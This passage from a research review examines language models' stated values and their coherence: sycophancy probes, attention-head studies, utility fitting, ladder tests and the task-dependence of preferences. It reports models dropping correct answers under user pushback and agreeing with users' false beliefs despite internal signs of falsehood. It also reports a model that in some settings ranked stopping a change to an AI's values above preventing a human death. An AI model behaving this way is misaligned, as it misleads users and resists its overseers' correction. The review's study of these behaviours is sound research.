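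A direction is a pattern of activations, found by subtracting the average activations before the model keeps a right answer from the average before it gives a wrong one. The researchers compared only cases in which the same question had produced both results, so that the direction would not just separate hard questions from easy ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a wrong answer matches the direction better than a randomly chosen case in which the model kept the right answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They decided in advance that a direction had to reach 0.70 to be usable.

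| Model | AUROC | Right answers lost after pushback | Wrong answers corrected after pushback | Change in flip rate when the direction is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 17.9% | 3.6% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 31.0% | 7.9% | −2.1 points (unclear) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 23.7% | 13.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 18.3% | 19.4% | −4.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 15.1% | 22.9% | not tested |
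| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.569 | 34.6% | 9.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.655 | 44.2% | 17.8% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 | 31.9% | 33.3% | +1.4 points (unclear) |

No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction. The procedure itself probably worked, because it easily found a direction that separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it. The smallest Qwen model had only 17 questions with both results, too few for a firm conclusion.

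Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations reduced flips from 17.8% to 13.0%, leaving about three quarters of them. The same operation had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out an effect as large as Qwen's. One success in three attempts is limited support for a general mechanism. The direction may also partly reflect the text of the objection, because every comparison within a question involved different kinds of pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil found that directions computed separately for each kind of pushback were similar, so the text is unlikely to explain everything.

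When challenged, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters corrected wrong answers at about the same rate as they abandoned right ones, so the researchers also describe the challenges as roughly neutral for these models. But at equal rates, a model that is usually right becomes less accurate, because it has more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. If Qwen2.5-7B began with 70% of its answers right, it would lose 12.8 percentage points at those rates and regain only 5.8.

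Small effects of this kind are easy to create by accident. When the researchers ran one model with less precise arithmetic, about one in ten of the labels for its responses changed, so they used full precision throughout.

### Different objections, different mechanisms

The results may be weak because capitulation has more than one mechanism. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier parts of the text to the point where the model is about to write. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated which heads carry a user's opinion in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took a head's output from a run without the opinion, inserted it into a run with the opinion, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

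In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, early enough to bias the model's retrieval of its answer, which started only at layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Eight of the ten most influential attention heads were the same when the user named an answer in a later turn or described it without using any of its words. Only four were the same when the user just doubted the answer and asked "Are you sure?" Several heads that mattered only in this last case strongly encoded the original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it.

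This could explain Tran's results with trivia questions, in which disagreement made a model drop its answer and a named alternative determined the new one. Disabling the heads that carry opinions might therefore do little to stop a model from giving in to objections that name no alternative.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models still register a false belief as false when they agree with it. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that distinguished true statements from false ones also distinguished users' correct opinions from their incorrect ones. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements stayed at about 70%. The heads seem to help the model resist false claims.

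The title is stronger than this evidence supports. Activations that differ between true and false claims show that the network has information about the error, but that information may be too weak to determine the answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% both before and after silencing, no better than guessing, so that test can't show that its knowledge was intact. Chen and colleagues add that heads found by contrasting right and wrong opinions probably track truth rather than the opinion itself. This is compatible with Pandey's claim that a signal of falsehood remains, but it means these heads may not be the source of the pressure to agree.

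### Compliance or too much weight on evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether sycophancy has much to do with pleasing the user. They added wrong answers to factual questions and varied who endorsed the answers. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna followed experts and reference works more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

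The models agreed with the user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would see it. This is evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to the audience. It is weaker evidence about how the models came to agree with users, because training on people's approval could teach a model to do so whether or not the user will see the answer.

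Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% vs. 78%), but it also adopted fewer suggestions from sources described as reliable (27% vs. 98%). Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected many useful corrections. Instructions to avoid sycophancy lowered adoption of both kinds of suggestion.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause in two small open models. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from outside sources, about a third were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some, but not all,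 of the same weights.

These findings are compatible with compliance in Yao and colleagues' sense, because a model can follow a professor more readily than a stranger even if its confidence in its own answer has no effect. Shapira and colleagues varied the source but did not compare answers with different levels of confidence, so their results don't show whether confidence affects how the newer Claude and GPT models respond.

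### Questions without a correct answer

Researchers need access to a model's weights to alter its activations, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Most of this evidence concerns factual questions, where researchers can look for an internal signal of truth or falsehood to check whether the model's original judgment survives. They have no such signal to look for when a model chooses between, for example, intensive care and comfort care.

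In Pandey's tests, many of the same attention heads were active when models agreed with a user on a contested question with no factual answer as when they agreed with a factual error, but the patterns the heads produced were almost unrelated. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattery or with excessive support for a user's moral views. A detector built on trivia questions could therefore miss a model that abandons a sound moral judgment.

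Resampling from the middle of a trace does work for such questions, because it only requires counting how often the model makes each decision. It could show which sentence changes a recommendation from treating a patient to waiting, and whether the model's stated reason affects the recommendation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 50 sentences takes 5,000 partial runs. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for later analysis, not for monitoring a model as it works.

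## Tests of whether a model's choices fit together

Resampling a reasoning trace can show what influences one recommendation, but not whether that recommendation is consistent with the model's other choices. Suppose a model always prefers respecting a patient's wishes to a longer life, a longer life to a lower cost, and a lower cost to respecting the patient's wishes. Repeating any one of these comparisons will give the same answer each time, yet no ranking of the three is consistent with all the answers. Conversely, a model that splits 60 to 40 on one question may have a consistent ranking in which those two options are close together.

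Researchers therefore compare many of a model's choices to test their coherence, meaning how well a single ranking of priorities could account for them.

### Fitting one ranking to thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models have coherent values and that larger models have more coherent ones. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model had to say which outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

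They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because a model's choices vary between runs, they let each outcome's utility vary too, around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.5, a kayak 0.8 and a mug 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the horse over the kayak 76% of the time, the kayak over the mug 79% of the time, and the horse over the mug 93% of the time.

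To fit the utilities, software works in the other direction, adjusting the averages and variances until the predicted rates are as close as possible to the observed ones. If the model usually chose the horse over the kayak and the kayak over the mug, but chose the horse over the mug only 30% of the time, no set of utilities could match all three rates.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers used 8,965 of them to fit an average and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in total, and then predicted the model's preferences on other pairs. For GPT-4o, 92.0% of the predictions were right, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy was generally higher for models that scored better on a test of general knowledge.

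Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, were rarer in more capable models. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5% even if the logarithm is base 10.

They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, much more often than they would by chance.

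### Whether a utility function comes too cheaply

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a good fit proves little, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's (2014) argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. They argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

Taken literally, the objection is too strong for this method. Each outcome must keep the same utility in every comparison, so no set of utilities can fit a cycle of preferences, and the utilities fitted to the random program's choices gave useless predictions. But the held-out pairs contained the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used for fitting, so predicting them does not show how a model would judge an outcome outside that set. Many of the pairs were probably easy, too. Almost any system trained on human writing would prefer a fall in poverty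 to an asteroid strike, and enough such pairs would raise the accuracy even if the model's choices between closely matched outcomes followed no ranking.

Tests of transitivity, the requirement that preferences contain no cycles, have a similar limitation. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They used two definitions of transitivity that allow for choices that vary by chance.

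Under weak stochastic transitivity, if the model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. The mixture model instead supposes that the chooser draws a complete ranking at random on each run and follows it. This requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three options. A chooser can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a model follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It chooses A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, but A over C only one third of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, although it follows a coherent ranking on every run.

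Across 60,000 choices and 600 statistical tests, Song and colleagues found substantial evidence against transitivity only 11 times, always in versions trained for chat. This is limited evidence of coherence, because a model that answers at random chooses each gamble half the time, which satisfies both conditions. A model that always picks the first option also satisfies them once the researchers pool the two orders in which the gambles were presented. The versions without chat training may therefore have shown no violations either because their preferences were orderly or because they had no preferences.

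### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues designed a test of how preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases, such as when the options are hard to compare. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. The original and its six variations form a ladder of seven steps.

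GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put all seven steps in the intended order, and found no strong evidence that the steps changed anything other than the chosen property.

The researchers compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. They ran each comparison 20 times at temperature 0 and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials. This makes 4,200 choices per ladder and about 420,000 per model. They tested 16 configurations of ten models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two configurations.

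Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, where a win means the model chose the ladder's outcome. For example, a ladder might describe a new painkiller, from one that barely works to one that ends the pain completely, and the comparison outcome might be receiving a horse.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
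| Win rate | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

This curve fails the main test, strict monotonicity, because the win rate dips between steps 4 and 5. A curve that jumped up and down at random would get the same result. A second measure is the share of the variation explained by the closest curve that never dips. Here, that curve replaces both 50% and 45% with 47.5% and explains 99.7% of the variation.

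When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves had no dips. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

| Model | No dip, reasoning off | No dip, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
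| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% | not tested | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | not available | 81.5% | not available |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not available | 83.6% | not available |
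| GLM-4.5 before chat training | 10.1% | not available | 87.4% | not available |

Larger models did not reliably have fewer dips. GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The version of GLM-4.5 without chat training is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers used its internal probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny fall could count as a dip.

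Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models tested both with and without it, but in all six it lowered the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend. One explanation is that reasoning flattened some curves. A flat curve never dips, so a model that prefers the horse to all seven painkillers passes the main test even though its choice never changes along the ladder.

Flat curves may be reasonable, since preventing a nuclear war should beat every version of a pay rise, but they provide little evidence about coherence. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves had no dip and only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% had neither a dip nor such a trend. Its first place in the table may therefore be partly due to comparisons in which the steps did not affect its choices.

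### Whether the dips could be noise

A model whose choices fit together can still fail the main test by chance. Suppose its true win rates on two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%. With 20 independent trials of each, the step with the higher true rate will get fewer wins about 32% of the time. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, this happens only about 7% of the time.

The problem is worse over a whole ladder. Suppose a model's true win rate rises steadily from 35% on the first step to 65% on the seventh. Three of the six comparisons between neighbouring steps (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6) use separate sets of trials. In 68% of curves, the measured win rate will fall in at least one of these three comparisons, so fewer than a third of curves can pass even though the model's preferences are perfectly ordered.

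This objection is much weaker because the models were run at temperature 0. A fully deterministic model would give ten identical answers in each order, so its win rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A rate of 50% would mean that it picked the same letter whichever outcome that letter stood for. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly near 0% or 100%, so this kind of sampling error probably caused only a minority of the dips.

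However, temperature 0 can also turn a negligible difference between two scores into a large dip, because the choices don't show how close the scores are. If the painkiller scores slightly higher than the horse at step 4 and slightly lower at step 5, the model will choose the painkiller every time at step 4 and never at step 5. Those choices contradict each other, but they don't show that the model's preference changed much.

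Temperature 0 also weakens the paper's test for an upward trend. The test treats the 20 trials as independent, but a nearly deterministic model gives only about two independent results for each pair, one in each order. Trends will therefore appear significant too easily.

The other checks show that the models didn't ignore the steps altogether, but a coherent model with some noise would produce the same results. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation on average. In another check, the researchers used the step and the identity of the comparison outcome to predict choices on comparisons they had held back. The average AUROC was 0.918 with the true steps and 0.664 with shuffled steps, and the true steps did significantly better on 95.1% of ladders.

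The paper defines two further tests that bear directly on the question but reports no results from either. One simulates new trials from the observed win rates to see how often chance alone would create a dip, and the other counts only dips that exceed the margin of error. Even these tests would need new wordings of each ladder to be convincing, because repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds very little information.

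Some dips may also occur where the model disagrees with the ladder's order. The direct comparisons include many easy ones, such as step 1 against step 7, so disagreement may be more common between neighbouring steps. If all the errors fell there, the average model would have chosen the lower step in about 9% of comparisons between neighbours. But such disagreement can't explain all the dips. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the higher step in 99.0% of direct comparisons, so it could have chosen the lower of two neighbouring steps at most 3.5% of the time. Since 58.7% of its curves had at least one dip, dips must have occurred between at least 10% of neighbouring steps, so some of its choices contradicted its own ranking of the ladder.

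The failure rate looks less dramatic per step. Each curve had six steps, so if dips occurred independently, a dip on 8% of steps would leave only about 61% of curves without one. This helps to reconcile the results with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. They counted single triples of outcomes that usually had little in common, while Ajayi and colleagues tested outcomes that differed only slightly, and a curve could fail at any step.

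### Religion and personal freedom

Dips were most common in curves about religion and personal freedom. With reasoning on, 57% of curves about religion and 61% of those about personal freedom had at least one dip, compared with 11% of those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, so the models learned conflicting judgments from their training data. They argue that simple noise would have affected all topics equally.

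Both inferences are uncertain. The religion result rests on a single ladder, the personal freedom result on three and the life and species result on four, so a few badly written steps could account for the gap. Noise may also differ across topics, because a model is more likely to show a dip when the ladder's outcome and the comparison are closely matched, and some topics may have more close matches than others. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would take many more ladders on each contested topic.

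### The same choice within a different task

Other researchers kept the options the same and changed the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models included Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could reason briefly before choosing.

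In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as whose people are "cooler" and which country is more democratic. Choices differed significantly between two tasks in 37% of the tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also measured the effects of paraphrasing and temperature. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of that model's tests too, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for temperature. Chance alone produces a significant result in about 5% of tests, so temperature had no visible effect and paraphrasing had little.

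The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two tasks. The changes were largest for outcomes about animals and human lives. They were smallest for world events, probably because these included extremes such as nuclear war.

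Important changes can occur even when the correlation is 0.96. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A safety tester who used only one setting could report either that the model puts human life first or that it does not, depending on the setting.

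Exchange rates between outcomes also changed. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

Part of that difference is due to chance, as with any gap between a highest and a lowest estimate. The typical difference between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The comparison with paraphrasing comes from the country rankings, so it does not show how much the exchange rates would have varied if the task had stayed the same. Even so, a precise exchange rate from a single setting poorly describes a model's values.

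The task may also give the model a legitimate reason to choose differently. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want the view a typical Reddit user would express, and a good ghostwriter would supply it. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it inferred about the user's expectations. Either change has the same practical effect on a company that relies on the model's choices.

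When the prompt contained no task, all five models ranked countries of the Global North, broadly the richer ones, higher than they did on average, so such prompts are not a neutral baseline. Most earlier researchers had used only prompts of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive. Greater capability may therefore make a model's choices more orderly within one setting and more responsive to a change of setting.

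### Short answers, long answers and repeated ones

The values a model expresses can also depend on how much it writes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five families of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is linked to values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it secret is linked to values such as privacy and independence.

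In the short format, the model only chose an action. The researchers rated its values with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. If the model kept choosing actions linked to honesty, honesty's rating rose. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most important values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and the researchers ranked a value higher the earlier it appeared.

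Rankings from short answers correlated only weakly with rankings from long answers, and even long answers often implied different rankings when they contained different numbers of arguments. Training the models to be assistants made them somewhat more consistent.

Unreliable measurements can also produce weak correlations. If each method recovered a fixed ranking with a reliability of 0.5, the two results would correlate at only 0.5 even if the model's values were the same in both formats. Rankings from repeated long answers at temperature 0.9 did not fully agree, so some of the disagreement between formats must come from chance. The order of the arguments may also reflect what reads well rather than what the model values. The study is good evidence against using a multiple-choice test to predict how these models will argue in an essay, but weaker evidence that they have no lasting preferences.

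Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue the opposite, that a stable core lies beneath the variation. They first ran two kinds of task five times each on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0.2. Both models answered mathematical problems consistently, but their predictions of which emoji belonged with a tweet varied between runs on more than half of the queries.

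Predicting an emoji is a strange test of values. Several emojis may suit a tweet equally well, while a mathematical problem usually has one right answer, so the difference between the tasks may only show that models vary more when many answers are acceptable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the variation was not random, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. That suggests a lasting tendency, but it could be a tendency to choose popular emojis.

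For their main evidence, they put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The comparison used ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The leading models clustered tightly in a region where few people fall. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across their own answers than people within any single country varied from one another.

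That comparison makes the models' values look more fixed than they may be. It sets the variation within one model against the differences between many people, but one person's repeated answers to the survey would also vary less than a whole country's. Any set of varying answers also has an average, so finding a centre does not show that anything keeps it from moving.

Changing the situation is a better test of whether the centre is stable, and the results were mixed. Descriptions of social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and descriptions of social hierarchy shifted six. Power, pleasure and excitement moved most, while benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare barely changed, so some values may be much more stable than others. Reasoning made the models less sensitive to most of these descriptions but about 13% more sensitive to those involving risk.

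### One imperfect source or many local responses

The first reading of this evidence is that a model has stable values but expresses them imperfectly. Near-ties, awkward wording and the order of the options would disturb its choices without changing its underlying ranking. This reading explains why broad rankings survive a change of task, why utilities predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them, and why a higher step on a ladder usually wins more often. It also fits the benefit of reasoning, if reasoning gives the model more chance to apply its values.

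The other reading is that each prompt produces its own response, with no common source. Ajayi and colleagues associate this with Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describe a model as containing a vast number of possible characters instead of one stable identity. A school essay may then bring out one character and a Reddit post another. This reading more naturally explains the systematic differences between tasks, which random errors around one ranking would not produce. It also allows each character to be coherent, as in the example of a model that produces a cycle by switching between three rankings.

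Broad agreement between a model's choices does not show that it has settled views, because the agreement could come from the training data. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. Human writing generally implies, for example, that a life matters more than a mug. A model could apply that judgment in every role it plays and still have no settled view on how to trade a patient's comfort against a small chance of survival.

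The two readings lead to different predictions about how a model will choose in an untested setting. If a model has one ranking and expresses it with errors, averaging its choices over several tasks should remove most of the errors, and the average should predict its choices in a new task about as well as any ranking could. If its values depend on the task, the average will only summarise the tasks it came from, and a ranking fitted to the new task will predict clearly better. Trhlik and colleagues have released their dataset of 1.2 million choices, so researchers could already test this by fitting utilities to four of the settings and predicting the fifth. They would need to score pairs of options with similar utilities separately, since the average will predict the easy choices correctly on either reading.

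## When instability reflects uncertainty and when it reflects missing values

A model that recommends treating a patient in one run and waiting in the next may have a settled ranking of the two options that it applies imperfectly, or it may have no ranking at all. The two answers alone aren't enough to tell which. The instruction may also be ambiguous. A hospital can fix that by rewriting it, but rewriting won't help if the model gives no weight to the patient's interests.

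A value here is a lasting tendency to treat a certain kind of fact as a reason for or against an action. A model that values patients' wishes will lean towards what the patient wants across many cases, although other reasons may sometimes outweigh those wishes.

### Eight explanations of a reversal

- The model is uncertain about the facts. It can't tell whether the patient's infection is bacterial.
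- The model is uncertain about what is right. It knows the prognosis but not whether the family's wishes should outweigh the doctors' judgment.
- The options are tied. Two antibiotics work equally well and have equally bad side effects.
- The options cannot be ranked. Neither is better, yet they aren't equally good, as may be true of a longer life and a more comfortable one.
- The instruction is ambiguous. "Choose the best option" could mean the best for this patient or the best use of the hospital's beds.
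- The wording carries information. A nurse who writes "only a slight fever" may be passing on a judgment about how ill the patient is.
- The model defers to the user. It recommends whatever the user seems to want.
- No value guides the choice. Chance or an irrelevant detail decides it, and the patient's interests do nothing to prevent this.

Several of these can operate at once. The first four make a choice close or leave it open, and a sampling decoder can then produce different decisions on different runs, which explains the reversal without justifying it.

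### Why uncertainty does not justify a random choice

Suppose a model must choose between two drugs, A and B, exactly one of which will work, and it is 60% confident in A. Always choosing A succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing A in 60% of runs and B in the rest succeeds only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

In general, if the model's confidence in A is p and it chooses A with probability q, its chance of success is

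qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

When A is more likely than not to be right, every increase in the model's probability of choosing A raises its chance of success, so it should choose A every time. Choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right is a mistake that psychologists call "probability matching".

| Confidence in A | Success if the model always chooses A | Success with probability matching | Loss |
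|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50.0% | 1.0 point |
| 60% | 60% | 52.0% | 8.0 points |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82.0% | 8.0 points |
| 99% | 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point |

Splitting decisions between the two drugs does little harm when they are almost tied. It does the most harm at 75% confidence, where the model clearly favours one drug but still chooses the other in a quarter of runs.

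Unequal stakes change which option is best, but they don't make random choice better. Suppose the feverish patient has a 40% chance of a bacterial infection. Waiting does 10 units of harm if the infection is bacterial, and treating does 1 unit of harm if it is not. The expected harm is 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for treating and 4 (0.4 × 10) for waiting. The model should recommend treatment every time, even though the infection is probably not bacterial. Recommending it in only 40% of runs would raise the expected harm to 2.64.

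With these stakes, treatment is better whenever the chance of a bacterial infection is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A doctor who thinks the chance is 50% is as unsure as possible about whether the patient has one, but the decision to treat is easy. If the doctor thinks the chance is 9%, the decision is close, even though the patient probably has no bacterial infection. Uncertainty about the facts therefore justifies wavering only when it also makes the choice close.

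The same argument applies to uncertainty about what is right, provided the model can compare how much is at stake on each moral view. If it is 60% confident that following the family's wishes is right, and a mistake would be equally serious either way, it should follow them on every run.

### When a random choice is reasonable

An exact tie is the simplest exception, since chance then costs nothing.

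If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a fair lottery gives each an equal chance and avoids favouring either for a bad reason. But picking a patient by sampling a model's tokens isn't a fair lottery. The odds might be 70 to 30, or depend on the patients' names, and a clinician who dislikes the result can run the prompt again. If a model's policy is to use a lottery, it should recommend one on every run and leave the draw to a procedure people can check.

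Random choice can also be a good strategy against an opponent. Suppose an inspector can visit only one of two warehouses each night, and a smuggler can learn the inspector's habits. An inspector who always visits the warehouse more likely to hold the goods will catch nobody once the smuggler moves to the other. Choosing between them at random, with equal odds, catches the smuggler half the time wherever the goods are. This reason doesn't apply to diagnosis, because an infection doesn't adapt to the doctor's habits.

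Finally, developers might want a model's answers to reflect the range of human views. Chandak and colleagues call this distributional pluralism, a term from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). If physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, a model that meets this standard recommends each option in about those proportions. The models they tested fell far short of this standard. On the typical case, the physicians were about as divided as a panel of 25 that splits 18 to 7, while 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation on all ten runs of their own typical case.

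It isn't obvious that models should meet this standard when they advise patients. If physicians split 18 to 7 on a case, a model that matched the split would give 28% of patients the minority recommendation without telling them that most physicians disagreed. Every patient would learn more from a consistent answer that described the disagreement. But Chandak and colleagues identify a drawback of consistency. One widely used model could apply the same priorities to a whole population, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different views. A hospital could reduce this problem by asking patients about their priorities, so that the advice varied with what each patient values.

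In none of these cases does doubt itself justify the random choice.

### How uncertainty should show instead

An uncertain model can state its confidence, ask a question, refer the decision to someone else, or choose the option that would do less harm if wrong. It can do any of these consistently from run to run. In the fever example, suppose a quick test would settle whether the infection is bacterial, and the delay would do 0.3 units of harm. Treating at once has an expected harm of 0.6 units, so the model should recommend the test every time.

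People sometimes respond to hard cases in this way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants interviewed about who should receive a kidney said they needed more information to reach a firm judgment, and that this information might change their initial one.

Models seem to do this less readily. In the clinical study, they nearly always recommended an option, even when they were free not to. Their answers did cover both sides, mentioning an average of 86% of the values that favoured each option. But mentioning a competing value is different from expressing doubt, because a confident adviser can also list a recommendation's drawbacks.

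The instructions can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent models disputes without instructions, their software found no verdict in 21% of the replies. When told to choose from a list of verdicts, the models declined to judge in at most 2% of cases, even though the list included a request for more information. The software overcounted missing verdicts in the replies to prompts without instructions, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, a test that pushes a model to commit may record reversals where the model would have asked a question or qualified its answer in an ordinary conversation.

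### Ties and options that cannot be ranked

Philosophers use small improvements to tell whether two options are tied or cannot be ranked. In Joseph Raz's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical career. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers can't have been equal.

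Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A+ is slightly better than A but still not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

Some philosophers conclude from the argument that no comparison holds between the two options. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, instead defends a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". For example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. Chang considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. She argues that such a small difference in creativity can't determine whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so if Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, he must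 also be comparable with Michelangelo.

Others, including John Broome, think the cases are vague. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Or one career may be better, but people don't know enough to tell. These disputes matter less for testing a model, because on all these views a slight improvement to one option may fail to settle the choice, whereas it would settle the choice if the options were exactly tied and the chooser knew it.

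Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the corresponding pattern in a person's preferences. The person has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". He then adds risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which outcome each of two actions produces:
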